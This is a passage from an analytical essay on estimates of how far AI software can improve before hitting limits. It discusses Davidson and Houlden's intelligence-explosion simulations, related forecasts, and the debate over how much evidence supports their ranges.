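Forecasters care about the limit partly because it could affect progress long before anyone reaches it. Davidson and Houlden simulate a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then do the same work faster. Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last.

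Their median starting value for *r* is 1.2. They assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. It therefore drops below 1, and progress starts to slow, after a sixth of the distance, which is 1 OOM if the limit is 6 OOMs away and 2.7 OOMs if it is 16 OOMs away. With their highest starting value, 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for 72% of the distance, or between 4.3 and 11.6 OOMs.

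Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* at 1.7 from past data, then lowered it to a starting value of 1.2 because software will be closer to its limit by the time AI takes over research. They based this reduction on a limit about 10 orders of magnitude away, so a mistake about the limit would also make the starting value wrong.

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, counting both chips and software, so 6 to 16 OOMs is 6 to 16 years of progress. For software alone, at the sixfold annual rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, the same gain would take about 8 to 21 years without acceleration. At the threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites, it would take about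 13 to 34 years. These annual rates are also very uncertain, so converting OOMs into years adds another large uncertainty.

### Other published totals

Forethought had already published two similar totals in March 2025. Its essay on physical limits started from a hypothetical GPT-6, 5 OOMs below the brain, and added Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs for gains beyond the brain. This gave a total of 9 to 15 OOMs, which Forethought summarized as 12, the midpoint. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) gives about 12 OOMs in its main text and about 13 in its summary, without explaining the difference. It equates the larger figure with roughly four jumps in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Neither total is independent evidence for the August estimate, because all three use the same figure of 10^24 FLOP for the brain and much the same guesses about gains beyond it.

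The totals also have different starting points. In a variant of their simulation that starts with the AI of 2025, Davidson and Houlden add 3 OOMs for the software progress they expect before AI takes over research. The last row of the table shows their method applied to the models that Anthropic described in December 2026.

| Start of the count | Gap to the brain | Gains beyond the brain | Total |
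|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, assumed to need 10^29 FLOP (March 2025) | 5 OOMs | 4 to 10 | 9 to 15 |
| AI able to take over research, assumed to need 10^28 FLOP (August 2025) | 2 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 |
| AI of 2025 (August 2025) | – | – | 9 to 19 |
| A Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP (recalculated) | about 2 | 4 to 10 | 6 to 12 |

Most of the recalculated total comes from gains beyond the brain. When Forethought assumed a gap of five orders of magnitude, the human example supported a third to a half of the total. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, it supports a sixth to a third. These estimates therefore depend more on guesses than they did in 2025.

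In an earlier forecasting model, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, efficiency grows toward a similar limit, expressed as a multiple of its 2023 level. The default range for that limit comes from a poll of Epoch AI staff. Such a poll could show how much informed people disagree, but its results are still opinions.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, focuses instead on research taste, meaning how well an AI chooses experiments and learns from the results. Progress in their simulations slows if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them. In the median case, each doubling of the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings take less time.

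Their simulations include limits to intelligence, but they report that these usually make little difference before AI reaches superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as the best people exceed an ordinary professional, at virtually every cognitive task. Whether limits matter before that point depends on how much improvement is needed to reach it. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate that an AI researcher this far above the best human researchers is 6 OOMs beyond the AI that first takes over research, and that superintelligence in every field might take 4 more. If the limit were at the low end of their own range, AI would stop improving at about the level of that superhuman researcher. The two forecasts are compatible only if the limit is well above 6 OOMs or if superintelligence takes less improvement than Davidson and Houlden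 estimate.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett seem far more pessimistic. They doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress, according to Davidson and Houlden. But an explosion could stall long before software reaches its limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers two possible bottlenecks, a fixed supply of chips for experiments and the time it takes to train each new model. Suppose that a company's automated researchers improve its software tenfold and then run out of ideas that they can test on its chips. This would confirm Erdil and Barnett's doubt, but it would not show that software has only one OOM left to gain, because the researchers could continue if the company bought more chips.

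### How much evidence supports the limits

The strongest criticism of Davidson and Houlden's estimate came from a reader in an online discussion of their paper. The reader asked why better algorithms should offer a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million, and why the gain from better data should stop at a factor of 300. Known physical limits hardly constrain these numbers. More broadly, the reader complained that a long paper with economic equations and thousands of simulated outcomes would lead people to overestimate the evidence behind it.

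Davidson agreed about the range for better algorithms. He said it was meant to cover every improvement not listed elsewhere and was especially poorly grounded. He had produced the estimates by asking various people how a machine might learn more efficiently than a brain and how large they thought each gain could be, then having others review the answers. He accepted that a much wider range would also be reasonable, which would make very large intelligence explosions more likely. He also thought a week of further research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

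He defended the simulations. The model itself takes only four lines of code, and writing it down lets other people see what follows from their own assumptions. He also rejected the charge that the paper contains no evidence about how large an explosion might be, and gave five kinds:

- The returns to research may already be too low for progress to accelerate.
- Ten OOMs would be a very large gain compared with past progress in most technologies.
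- The gap between AI and the brain could have turned out much larger or smaller.
- Readers can check the reasoning behind some of the gains, such as more training and human variation.
- People with relevant expertise thought of several other gains that might be large.

The first of these concerns how long an explosion would last, the second gives a reason to doubt high totals, and the third concerns only the part of the total below the brain. Only the last two directly support the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain, and the largest gain that readers can check implies a brain-equivalent model of 300 million parameters. The critic is therefore right that almost nothing establishes the upper end. The evidence for some improvement beyond the brain is better, because it would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible learner under such tight constraints.

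Davidson and Houlden added warnings to the paper after this exchange, including one that physical constraints and better algorithms could each matter more than their upper estimates suggest.

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden argued for a wider range. He noticed that the upper ends of the seven gains multiply to 14 OOMs, not the 12 given in the paper, and Davidson corrected the figure. Finnveden also thought 14 was not so implausible, because nobody has experience of what arbitrarily advanced technology can do and because the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. He admitted that the transistor was a favourable example.

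Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the seven gains start from the brain. He instead compared the brain's energy efficiency with the ceiling set by Landauer's limit. The brain performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, nearly 6 OOMs below that ceiling. This shows that evolution can stop several OOMs short of a physical limit, but the comparison is about hardware, not learning.

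He also reran the simulations with the gains beyond the brain extended to 16 OOMs, a figure he considered reasonable but higher than he would choose. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from around 15% to around 25%. This fits how *r* falls in the model. Modest explosions usually end because returns are low, so only those with high returns get far enough to benefit from a more distant limit.

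Another reader asked where automated researchers would find more data, since much recent progress came from using existing internet text. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI systems would have to create new training data themselves, for example by building practice environments. He thought this might still work well, because most internet text is poorly suited to teaching the skills that models lack. Better data account for up to 2.5 OOMs of the total, so it matters a great deal whether AI systems can produce such data using less computation than the data save.

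One reason Davidson and Houlden gave to doubt their high figures was that Epoch AI had found a gain of 2 OOMs in three years for models at the level of GPT-2, but no examples of much larger gains. Finnveden also pointed out that this is a downward gain, a reduction in the compute needed to reproduce an old level of ability. It is weak evidence about upward gains, which the estimate counts. Davidson agreed and suggested that researchers could measure upward gains directly by training the best possible model with the compute used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then using the scaling laws of that time to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. He did not know of anyone who had done this.
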